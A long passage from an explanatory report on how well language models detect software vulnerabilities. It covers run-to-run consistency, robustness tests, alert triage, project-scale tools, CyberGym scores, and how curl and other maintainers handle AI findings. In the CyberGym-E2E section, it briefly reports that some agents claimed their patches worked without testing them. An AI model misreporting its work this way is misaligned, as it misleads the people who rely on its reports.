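For 59.7% of the CVEs, the chain needed code beyond what the fix had changed. Supplying that code raised F1 on these cases by 7.5 to 13 points across four models. Agents usually found most of it on their own. They had read 95.6% of the essential lines for flaws they detected and 87.2% for flaws they missed. This suggests that many misses came from misunderstanding the code rather than failing to open it.

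The researchers also compared both scoring methods with human judgements of 400 reports.

| Model that wrote the reports | Yes-or-no scoring agreed with people | Chain scoring agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% |

Chain scoring is clearly better, but its results still differed from human judgements on 22% to 34% of the reports. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the four models tested, although replacing its judgements with human ones did not change the models' ranking. ChainVul consists of public CVEs, mostly in C and C++, so a model's training data may have included an explanation of a flaw's cause.

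## Does a model give the same security verdict twice?

A model often gives different security verdicts on the same code. Two identical scans can produce quite different lists of flaws. A model may also change its verdict when someone renames a variable or rewords the question, although neither change affects the code's safety. Running a model several times and comparing the answers removes many of the errors that vary from run to run, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

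### Where the variation comes from

Models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different verdicts. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this randomness but doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024) list several suspected reasons, including rounding in the arithmetic, unreliable calculations on graphics chips, and model designs that send each token through only part of the network. Agents' verdicts can vary more, because an early difference, such as which file an agent opens first, affects what it reads afterwards.

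Even a model with no randomness can change its verdict when the wording of the prompt or the code changes. Function names and comments often hint at whether code is safe, so a model may learn to rely on them instead of on what the code does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) links such failures to "shortcut learning", the use of surface patterns in place of the intended rule. It cites work in which changing only a prompt's formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

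Researchers have to subtract the first effect to measure the second. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example from outside programming, with models that judge whether text is safe. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after 7% to 9% of harmless rewordings, but it changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when nothing was reworded. The remaining difference of about one percentage point could be chance.

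### How often do identical scans agree?

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each with the same prompt and harness. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a static analyser called Snyk Code. They separated the models' findings that matched one of Snyk Code's from those that only a model reported. Of the 158 matched findings, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 model-only findings, 22 appeared in all five and 80 in just one.

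| Configuration | Model-only findings | Seen in one scan of five | Seen in all five | Matched findings seen in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 5 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 6 | 17% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 36 | 47% | 17% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 60 | 62% | 8% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 54 | 46% | 9% | 81% |

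The overall "nearly half" figure depends heavily on Sonnet 4.6, which produced 62 of the 80 one-off findings. Opus 4.6 reported few extra flaws and mostly repeated them.

Snyk has a commercial interest in the comparison because its analyser, Snyk Code, competes with these models. Snyk Code also supplied the answer key, so the best model's F1 of 75.4% measures agreement with Snyk Code, not accuracy, as Snyk (2026) points out. In one application, all 25 model scans reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed and that the company considers probably real. The repeatability figure is stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

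Even so, the contrast between stable and unstable findings is probably exaggerated. A model's finding counted as matching Snyk Code's if both named the same type of flaw, even in different parts of the application. A finding that only the model made counted as repeated only if the type, file and line were all the same, so one problem reported at line 12 in one run and line 14 in another counted as two one-off findings.

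Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), researchers at two Berlin universities, independently measured consistency in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*. They gave six models the full source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. They tested each model with five prompts per plugin and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. The table shows the share of each model's combinations that had the same outcome in all three runs.

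| Model | Same outcome in all three runs | Known flaw found, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 50% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 50% | 35% |

The most consistent model was not the best detector, because missing a flaw all three times also counts as consistent. Half of Qwen 3.5's individual outcomes changed between runs, but the totals don't show this because it found exactly 35% of the flaws every time.

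*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. Its tool uses fixed rules to select suspicious places in a program, and a model then judges each one. In ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, GPT-5 mini judged the same 8,115 places each time and reported between 125 and 147 flaws per scan. Together the scans flagged 243 different places, but only 56 appeared in every scan. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 93.1% of the places it judged, but most of the code was easy to dismiss.

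Nobody had confirmed those findings, so the unstable ones might have been mostly false alarms. But confirmed flaws can also appear in one run and not in another. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, two runs with the model GLM-5.3 on one application produced 127 and 115 confirmed security findings, and 82 of these appeared in both runs. Each run therefore missed some of the 160 flaws found in total. Snyk's matched findings may have been more stable because its applications were small and contained many familiar flaws.

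### Do harmless changes alter the verdict?

An early test showed both kinds of instability in one experiment. Ullah, Han and colleagues built the SecLLMHolmes test framework and used it on eight models (*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, 2023). One of its programs replaces certain characters with longer codes but reserves only four bytes for each original character. An ampersand becomes `&amp;`, which needs five bytes, so a long string of ampersands overflows the buffer.

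The researchers asked GPT-4 whether this program was vulnerable, ten times with each of three prompts, at temperature 0. With the plain question, GPT-4 never detected the flaw. It was right eight times when the prompt also called it a "helpful assistant" and twice when the prompt called it a "security expert". The role should not affect the verdict, and at temperature 0 the ten answers to each prompt should have been identical.

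Ullah and colleagues also changed the code without affecting its security. Some changes were trivial, such as extra spaces, new function names or code that never runs. Others were meant to mislead, such as naming a safe function `vulnerable` or adding a risky library function but using it safely. Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, caused leading models to give wrong answers in 17% to 26% of cases.

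Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on ten models, including several from 2025. They took 100 short programs from the Juliet suite and removed comments and names that revealed the answer. They then applied 26 kinds of harmless change, such as renaming variables and inserting code that does nothing. Every altered program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its meaning was unchanged. They scored the models with an F1 that counts a "vulnerable" verdict as correct only if the model also names the right cause.

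| Model | Plain prompt, original code | Plain prompt, altered code | Weakness type named, original code | Weakness type named, altered code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 87% | 71% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | 93% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 96% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 24% | 51% | 58% |
| Average of all ten | 53% | 27% | 62% | 48% |

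With the plain prompt, the average score halved, falling by 26.7 percentage points, which Lu and colleagues mistakenly describe as 26.7%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the falls, because it would raise about as many scores as it lowered, and 19 of the 20 scores fell. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt named the weakness type. Its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell, so it seems to have flagged more of the altered code.

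Other explanations are harder to rule out. Juliet is public, so models may have recognised the original programs and lost that advantage once the code looked different. The experiment's description also leaves unclear whether the originals used for comparison still contained the revealing comments; if they did, part of the drop comes from losing those hints. The result is good evidence that the models' scores on Juliet depend on surface features, but the size of the effect on ordinary code is uncertain.

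A model's robustness also depends on the agent it runs in. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* reports that models' robustness rankings can change when they run in a different agent.

#### Prompts in security code review

Yu, Liang and colleagues measured how prompts affect performance on a more realistic task. They took 534 files from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source projects, in which human reviewers had pointed out a security defect. Six models reviewed each file with up to five prompts, three times per prompt, at default settings. The researchers then rated by hand how well each answer identified the defect the reviewers had found.

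GPT-4 did best overall when the prompt included a list of ten broad CWE categories. On the Python files, the share of its answers that at least pointed towards the right defect rose from 9.3% with the basic prompt to 14.6% with the list. The same list reduced GPT-3.5's share from 2.7% to 0.3%, so a prompt that improves one model's answers can worsen another's. Neef and colleagues found that naming the correct type of flaw generally helped, while longer and more detailed instructions made little difference.

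The best static analysers pointed towards 1.2% of the defects in the Python files and 0.7% of those in C and C++. The comparison put the analysers at a disadvantage because they received single files without the rest of the project, and many of the defects were timing errors in parallel operations, which are difficult to detect without running the program.

The researchers measured consistency by calculating the entropy of the three ratings for each file. Entropy is zero if all three ratings are the same and rises as they spread over more categories. If the unit is bits, a two-to-one split scores 0.92. GPT-4 with the CWE list averaged 0.94 on Python, among the least consistent results in the study. GPT-4 Turbo averaged only 0.04 with another prompt, mainly because it hardly ever found anything; 98% of its answers there were no help in finding the defect.

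### Can several runs correct each other?

Suppose a model judges 1,000 alerts from a static analyser and gets 100 of them wrong in an average run. If its errors are random, it has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each alert in each run. The chance that at least two of three runs are wrong about an alert is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A majority vote would therefore reduce the 100 errors to 28. If the model misjudges the same 100 alerts every time, voting removes none of the errors. The middle column below combines these two cases. The model always misjudges the same 50 alerts and has a 1-in-19 chance of misjudging each of the other 950, which adds 50 errors per run on average.

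| Number of alerts, out of 1,000 | Random errors only | Half random, half shared | Shared errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in a single run | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong after a majority vote | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| All three runs agree on the wrong answer | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| The three runs disagree | 270 | 142 | 0 |

A stricter rule accepts a verdict only if all three runs agree and sends the other alerts to a person. With random errors, only one wrong verdict gets through, but the person has to read 270 alerts, so coverage (the share of alerts answered automatically) is lower. Neither rule removes errors that all three runs share, and a model with only shared errors looks perfectly consistent.

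In Snyk's data, keeping only the findings that appeared in at least three of five scans would remove 104 of the 161 model-only findings, although some of those may have been real. It would not remove a false SQL injection that all 25 model scans reported in one of the test applications. The application's `dbQuery` function only prints its input and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack.

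The real SQL injection that Snyk Code missed also appeared in all 25 scans, so agreement among runs did not distinguish it from the false report.

Different models can also miss the same flaw. One of the four WordPress flaws went undetected in all 90 runs by Neef and colleagues. The plugin makes a visitor's text safe, then alters it in a way that makes it dangerous again. According to the logs, the models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded that an attack was impossible. The vulnerable feature is also off by default, which may have led some models to ignore it.

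Repeated scans find more candidates, but each additional scan tends to add fewer new ones. In the Pillow test, three scans found on average 76% of the places that ten scans found, and five found 86%. Repetition could not have found 16 of the 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed in that version, because the tool's rules did not select them or a filter removed them before they reached the model.

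### Judging a static analyser's alerts

Static analysers often report far more alerts than people can check, so several groups have used models to dismiss the false ones. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, tested two methods that each run the model several times. Their consistency check compares the verdicts. Their reasoning evaluation gives the model the reasoning from each run and has it choose a verdict.

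They tested both methods on C programs from Juliet, SV-COMP (from a competition for verification tools) and FormAI (written by a language model). The models were o4-mini and two open models from OpenAI. On all three collections, recall was at least 98% and specificity (the share of false alerts correctly dismissed) was at least 94.8%. The consistency check alone was enough to reach these figures on Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI result used both methods.

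If 100 of 1,000 alerts were real, the model would keep 98 of them at those rates, along with about 47 of the 900 false ones. A reviewer would read about 145 alerts instead of 1,000, but the model would have dismissed two real flaws.

A real bug counts towards the 98% recall if the tool flags it for repair or for manual attention, so the model didn't necessarily reach a firm and correct verdict on each one. The researchers also found that o4-mini could often identify the original Juliet test case even after they had removed the identifying details. They therefore rely mainly on FormAI, which they labelled themselves without publishing the answers. In a few cases, encouragingly, the model's explanation persuaded them that their own label was wrong. But comparing verdicts with labels can't reveal cases where the model and the researchers made the same mistake.

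Another weakness of the reasoning evaluation is that the same model wrote the arguments and judged them. Hu and colleagues planted errors in structured records of a model's reasoning, then compared simple software checks with a model acting as judge. The software checks found gaps that the judge missed because the surrounding text was fluent. The judge also flagged records that had no planted errors.

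*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tries to control the input instead. It gives the model each CodeQL alert with the surrounding code and the path the suspicious data takes through the program. The prompt follows a fixed template, with extra guidance for the type of weakness, and the answer must follow a fixed format.

One of their examples shows why a model can help. A program puts a visitor's text into a list between two harmless words. It removes the first word, then takes the second of the two remaining items, which is always the other harmless word. CodeQL detects that the visitor's text entered the list and warns of an SQL injection. A model that follows the steps can determine that this text never reaches the database.

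Grok-4 had the best F1 on the OWASP benchmark, at 0.912, and GPT-5 had the best on alerts from seven real projects, at 0.955. But Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.910 on OWASP to 0.372 on the real projects, so a good result on one set of alerts doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The fixed template presents every alert in the same form, but the model's verdicts can still vary between runs, and a different template might produce different verdicts.

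*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that a similar combination removed 94% to 98% of false alerts at the Chinese technology company Tencent while keeping recall high. However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that evaluations of such systems measure only the end result, not how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence from the analyser. A model that tends to accept the analyser's findings will repeat the analyser's mistakes, even over many runs.

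Catching shared errors requires a check that fails in different ways from the model. Klieber and colleagues had the model write a program to trigger the suspected flaw. Their validity check rejected every program written for a false alarm, so one that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses a check that can dismiss a warning. The model only prepares a small test setup around the suspicious code, and a separate analyser determines whether the error can occur there. Because the model might leave the dangerous case out of the setup, the system compares the setup with the data path in the original warning. It dismisses the warning only if the setup passes this comparison and the analyser rules out the error.

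## How well do models find vulnerabilities across a whole project?

Coding agents can find real vulnerabilities in projects of hundreds of thousands of lines, but many of their reports are wrong. In two tests of general agents, between 14% and about 80% of the reported flaws were real, and most specialised tools did worse. The widely quoted scores above 80% on the CyberGym benchmark come from a different task, in which the agent is told about a flaw and has to trigger it.

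### From one function to a repository

A project's repository usually holds far more than a model can read at once, so an agent has to choose which parts to read. The projects in CyberGym have a median of 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is almost four million tokens, about 15 times the context limit of the agents tested in *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work.

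An agent also has to follow data between files. A *source* is a place where outside data enters a program, and a *sink* is an operation where that data can do harm. In the `get_value` example, the source might be the code that reads `index` from a network message, and the sink is the line that reads the array. An agent that misses a check between the two will report a flaw that doesn't exist.

Finally, the agent has to decide what to report. A function-level test requires one verdict per function, but an agent searching a whole repository can return any number of warnings, including none.

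### Recall without a complete list of flaws

People can measure a tool's precision by checking the flaws it reports, but they can measure recall only against known flaws, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project. Suppose a project has ten known vulnerabilities. A tool reports 20 flaws, including six of the ten, and experts confirm that four of the other 14 are also real. Precision is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and recall on the known flaws is 60%. But if the project actually contains 30 vulnerabilities, the tool has found only a third of them.

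Known flaws are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that existing methods could find. CyberGym takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models find flaws that fuzzers miss. An incomplete list of flaws can also make a tool's precision look too low, because a report of a genuine but unlisted flaw counts as a false alarm unless someone checks it by hand.

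### Two coding agents on 11 web applications

An early test, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), measured only precision. Semgrep ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 large open-source Python applications. Its security team then reviewed the agents' more than 400 findings.

Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, which made up 14% of its findings. Codex found 21, or 18%, according to DZone. The remaining 86% and 82%, which Semgrep calls "false positive rates", are shares of each tool's findings. They aren't comparable with the false positive rates in the function-level tests, which are shares of the safe code.

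The agents searched for six types of flaw, and a Chinese-language summary by fireman333 gives some results by type. Claude Code did comparatively well at finding pages that let one user open another user's records (22% of its findings were real), and Codex at finding ways to access files outside a permitted folder (47%). Both did very badly on injection flaws, where the agent has to follow data through several functions. Results also varied between runs, with the same prompt producing 3, 6 and then 11 findings on one application.

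Semgrep sells a static analyser and advertises its ability to trace data through a program, which the agents did badly in the test. The company's own staff also judged the findings. Both models are now old, and the test can't show how many flaws they missed.

### The January 2026 study of specialised tools

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, measured recall and precision separately. They used known flaws for recall and current versions of active projects for precision. The first version of the study, from January 2026, compared two traditional analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with five tools built around language models:

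- RepoAudit follows data from a source through up to three layers of function calls, with a model reading the code at each step.
- KNighter has a model turn an earlier security fix into a new rule for a traditional analyser.
- IRIS has a model label a project's sources and sinks. CodeQL then looks for paths between them, and the model reviews the results.
- LLMDFA also has a model define the sources and sinks, but explores every path with the model's help.
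- INFERROI looks for resources, such as open files, that a program never releases. A model labels the statements that acquire and release them, and ordinary software searches for paths with no release.

The tools ran on the models their developers recommended, which were GPT-4, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these was new by January 2026. Some tools put worked examples in their prompts, so they were not strictly zero-shot.

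The 222 known flaws covered eight types of weakness. The Linux kernel, which is written in C, contained 64 of the flaws, and Java projects contained the other 158. A tool got credit for a flaw if it reported the labelled place. To measure precision, the researchers ran the tools on 24 projects or parts of projects, ranging from 1,715 lines to about six million. Two researchers checked up to ten warnings from each tool on each project, which took more than 150 hours. The table adds up their results for each tool.

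| Tool | Known flaws found | Real flaws among checked warnings |
|---|---|---|
| INFERROI | 31 of 50 (62%) | 2 of 30 |
| RepoAudit | 27 of 64 (42%) | 2 of 67 |
| IRIS | 38 of 108 (35%) | 6 of 107 |
| LLMDFA | 0 of 42 | 1 of 15 |
| KNighter | 0 of 64 | 0 of 29 |
| CodeQL | 22 of 222 (10%) | 10 of 87 |
| Semgrep | 7 of 172 (4%) | 1 of 50 |

(The study counts 29 cross-site scripting flaws in one place and 31 in another. The totals here use 29.)

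Only 22 of the 385 checked warnings were real. The traditional analysers found few known flaws that the model-based tools had missed, at most three for each type of weakness. CodeQL had one of the better records on live projects, but every figure in the last column comes from a small sample.

RepoAudit's 42% recall overstates how well it finds flaws unaided, because the researchers told it the exact sources and sinks for each known flaw. Even with this help, it missed 13 flaws because it misread complicated control flow, and 11 because they depended on the timing of parallel operations. The study's headline recall of 21% for C and C++ understates RepoAudit's performance, because it averages RepoAudit's result with that of KNighter, which found nothing.

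Most of the zeros occur because the analysers' rules don't cover a project's own functions. In one kernel flaw, a function reserves memory for a network packet and then returns early without releasing it. CodeQL's rules cover standard functions such as `malloc`, but this code calls the kernel's own `dev_alloc_skb`. Li and colleagues attributed 62 of CodeQL's 64 misses in the kernel, and all of Semgrep's and KNighter's, to such mismatches. A team could do better by writing rules for its own functions, but it would need to know both the project and the analyser well.

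### What causes the false alarms?

Li and colleagues later expanded the study to 265 known flaws and 5,896 false positives. They added two more traditional analysers and two general agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Codex did most of the sorting by cause. The researchers checked 425 of its labels and agreed with 88%.

| Cause of the false alarm | All tools | Claude Code | CodeQL |
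|---|---|---|---|
| Mistook harmless code for a source, sink or other security-relevant operation | 63% | 42% | 16% |
| Didn't follow the code through enough functions or files | 15% | 19% | 36% |
| Overlooked a safeguard, such as a check or a release of memory | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Followed a path that the program can't take | 7% | 15% | 16% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 23% |

In one false alarm, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux kernel function that reserves memory and returns without releasing it if a later step fails. But the calling function detects the failure and runs a clean-up routine that releases the memory.

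RepoAudit made a mistake that could happen only with a whole repository. The text editor Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku, and no build of Vim contains both. The model treated two consecutive calls to the function as if each ran a different version. It also treated a variable named `new` as newly allocated memory, when the variable held only a small number.

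In January, the most common cause had been failing to follow the code far enough, which accounted for 136 of 363 false alarms. In the revised study, the researchers assigned each false alarm to the first cause that applied, starting with misidentified code. IRIS running on GPT-4 also produced so many warnings that it accounts for 1,640 of the 3,734 false alarms in the table's first row. The change since January therefore doesn't mean that the tools got better at following code.

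Traditional analysers can be just as noisy. CodeQL raised 6,345 warnings in the multimedia project GPAC, 4,827 of them because its programmers don't check whether certain functions return a null pointer. They omit the check because those functions never return one.

### Do general agents do better?

The two general agents had the highest recall on the known flaws, although they weren't designed for this task. They also raised far fewer warnings than the other tools on the 24 live projects. The table compares them with IRIS, which the researchers reran with GPT-5.4 on the 12 Java projects it supports.

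| Tool | Warnings | Counted as real | Average cost per project | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44 | 35 (80%) | $5.38 | 15 minutes |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 28 (21%) | $9.67 | 13 minutes |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | 268 | 57 (21%) | $2.02 | 36 minutes |

Codex therefore cost about $3.70 per real flaw and Claude Code about $8.30, not counting the time people need to check the warnings. RepoAudit cost an average of $173 per project with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $85 with GPT-5.4. CodeQL took 21 minutes on average and Semgrep took less than one, and neither had model fees.

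A newer model made a large difference to IRIS. In the January study, IRIS with GPT-4 produced about 2,800 warnings on the same 12 projects, and 6% of the warnings checked were real.

Codex's 80% needs more caution because the researchers used Codex to help judge the warnings, including its own, and checked only a sample by hand. If Codex misreads the same code twice, a false alarm counts as a real flaw. The judging may also have changed between the two versions of the study. In the January version, the researchers rejected all seven of IRIS's warnings about the web framework Spark, but in the revision they accepted all 11 as real. The newer model may instead have flagged different places in the code.

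Li and colleagues suggest that Codex was more precise because it put more effort into each warning, making 32 tool calls per warning compared with 21 for Claude Code. But Claude Code made almost twice as many calls in total, and its calls per warning were lower only because it reported three times as many flaws. Each tool ran once, so some of the difference in precision could also be chance.

The results are not directly comparable with those from the Semgrep test because the models are newer, the languages are different, and Li and colleagues searched each project for one assigned type of weakness. A team reviewing its own code usually doesn't know which type to expect.

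### What does CyberGym measure?

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, using 1,507 flaws from 188 C and C++ projects. In the standard task, the agent receives the code from just before the fix, a runnable copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw (median length 24 words). The description usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can test and revise its attempts.

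An attempt succeeds if the input causes a sanitizer error in the old version of the program but not in the fixed one. The second condition shows that the agent triggered the flaw in question and not a different one. Inputs that crashed both versions counted as failures, but some exposed new vulnerabilities, and others revealed that the developers' fix was incomplete. The researchers found 18 incomplete fixes this way and updated the benchmark to use later, complete ones.

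The benchmark has four levels of difficulty:

- Level 0 supplies only the code.
- Level 1, the standard task, adds the description.
- Level 2 adds a crash report that shows where the program failed.
- Level 3 adds the developers' fix.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.4% of the tasks at level 1 and 3.5% at level 0. Level 0 is closer to a search for unknown flaws, but its success rate understates how often the agent discovers flaws, because the agent gets no credit for finding a flaw other than the target.

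#### From 18% to 86%

| Model | Reported | Score at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 2025 | 22.0% (300 tasks) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 85.6% |

The first two results come from Wang and colleagues. The scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from LLM Stats, which collects benchmark results and lists all of its CyberGym figures as reported by the models' developers. The last score is OpenAI's, as reported in Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026), a Chinese news article about a model for security researchers.

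These scores come from different set-ups. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, warns against putting them in one chart, because Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507 tasks while some of the earlier results cover only 300. Wang and colleagues stopped each agent after 100 steps, and GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning. Part of the increase since 2025 may therefore come from more generous test conditions, but an increase this large must mostly reflect better models.

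Memorisation is harder to rule out for the 2026 models. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between four models' results on flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended. But the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so this comparison is impossible for models with more recent training data.

High scores also make it hard to tell the best models apart. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that frontier models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks that test these skills.

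### How can 85% on CyberGym and 14% precision both be true?

CyberGym measures an agent's success on flaws that are known to exist, so it doesn't measure precision, the share of an agent's warnings that are real. Suppose a project has 20 known flaws, and an agent that receives a description of each one triggers 17 of them, for a score of 85%. The developers then ask the same agent to review the code without any descriptions. Only 14 of its 100 warnings are real, so its precision is 14%. The 86 false alarms can't affect the 85% score, because every task in CyberGym contains a flaw.

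An agent in CyberGym can also try again without penalty when a wrong guess fails to crash the program, whereas in a code review a wrong guess may end up in the report.

Agents can use this check to filter their reports, including only flaws they have triggered. Wang and colleagues tried this on current versions of 431 projects, without giving the agents descriptions of any flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate new vulnerabilities. That list is much shorter than those most tools produced in the January study, but the method finds only flaws that make a program crash.

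### Finding flaws without a description

In tests by Shi and colleagues on CyberGym-E2E, the successor to CyberGym, GPT-5.4 triggered some flaw in 67.9% of the tasks, and it found, triggered and patched one in 65.9% of all tasks. It therefore patched the flaw in 97% of the tasks where it triggered one. Nearly all of its failures came from not finding a flaw or not triggering it.

The benchmark's closest equivalent to recall is the share of tasks in which the patch also stopped the crash the researchers had in mind. This was 22.2% for GPT-5.4 and 26.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 without a spending limit. Both figures probably understate what the agents could find, because one flaw is enough to complete a task. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many flaws as possible instead.

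Older models did much better with more time and money. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 4.4% of the tasks with a budget of $1 each and 20.7% with $10. Claude Opus 4.5, with no spending limit, went from 13.9% after 30 minutes to 34.1% after 90. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of time or money. In some failed runs, agents claimed that their patch worked when they hadn't tested it, so an agent's summary is poor evidence that it found anything.

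Shi and colleagues found no sign that memorisation had raised the scores. Without a spending limit, Opus 4.5 completed 34.2% of the tasks whose flaws were disclosed before its training data ended and 34.8% of those whose flaws were disclosed later.

Newer models have done well on other tests that combine finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Wonder had the top score on Vals AI's *CyberBench*, 80.4%, at a cost of $3.66 per task. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% at $1.34 per task. The best result on CWE-bench was 67.1%.

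BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* describes a private test with 100 unpublished web applications and interfaces. As of 25 November 2026, the best of 31 configurations, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The agents receive no source code and have to complete four successive stages of an attack, so the test measures a different skill from code review. Readers can't tell from the low scores whether the tasks were so hard because of the private flaws, the missing source code or the strict scoring. BB Arena also sells similar tasks to AI companies as training material, so it has an interest in showing that they are difficult for current models.

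## What happens when AI findings reach software maintainers?

In 2025, software maintainers complained that most AI-written security reports were worthless. By late 2026, most reports from the leading tools described real problems, but maintainers received more than they could check and fix. Several large programmes have published how many flaws their models found and how people assessed those findings. The counts show that models find real flaws in widely used software, but not how many they miss.

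### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025), who leads the project, wrote that it handled three to four security reports a week. Each took several of the team's seven members hours to days to assess, and only a small fraction described a real vulnerability. Two months earlier, he had published a post called *Death by a thousand slops* ("slop" is slang for worthless AI output). According to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, he stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because there were so many poor AI-generated ones.

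The reports improved within months. In a post from autumn 2026, reprinted in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg wrote that slop had been "practically gone" since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI, and he called them typically accurate, though much too long. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 CVEs published in its history up to May.

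Other projects report the same change. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also dates it to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected defenders access to stronger models. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL told Poireault that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. That figure measures the team's workload rather than the number of flaws, because it includes general enquiries.

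### One flaw in curl, hundreds in Firefox

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, saying the model was dangerously good at finding security flaws. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing. Stenberg accepted an offer to have curl scanned and described the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but he also wrote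 that AI tools in general are significantly better at finding flaws than traditional analysers.

Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 (OpenSSF, 2026). Mythos accounted for 271 of them. Anthropic's models have also found many flaws in smaller programs. Anthropic's published list (2026) includes 13 CVE records for the encryption library wolfSSL, one of them for a critical flaw that let an attacker forge certificates.

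This is partly because curl is far smaller than a browser and people had already searched it unusually thoroughly. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, so the easier flaws were gone.

But curl still contained many vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, reports that the June release fixed a record 18. AISLE found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl, which was probably in the code that Mythos scanned. The October release fixed another 22. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) rated one of these high severity, only the third such flaw since 2021.

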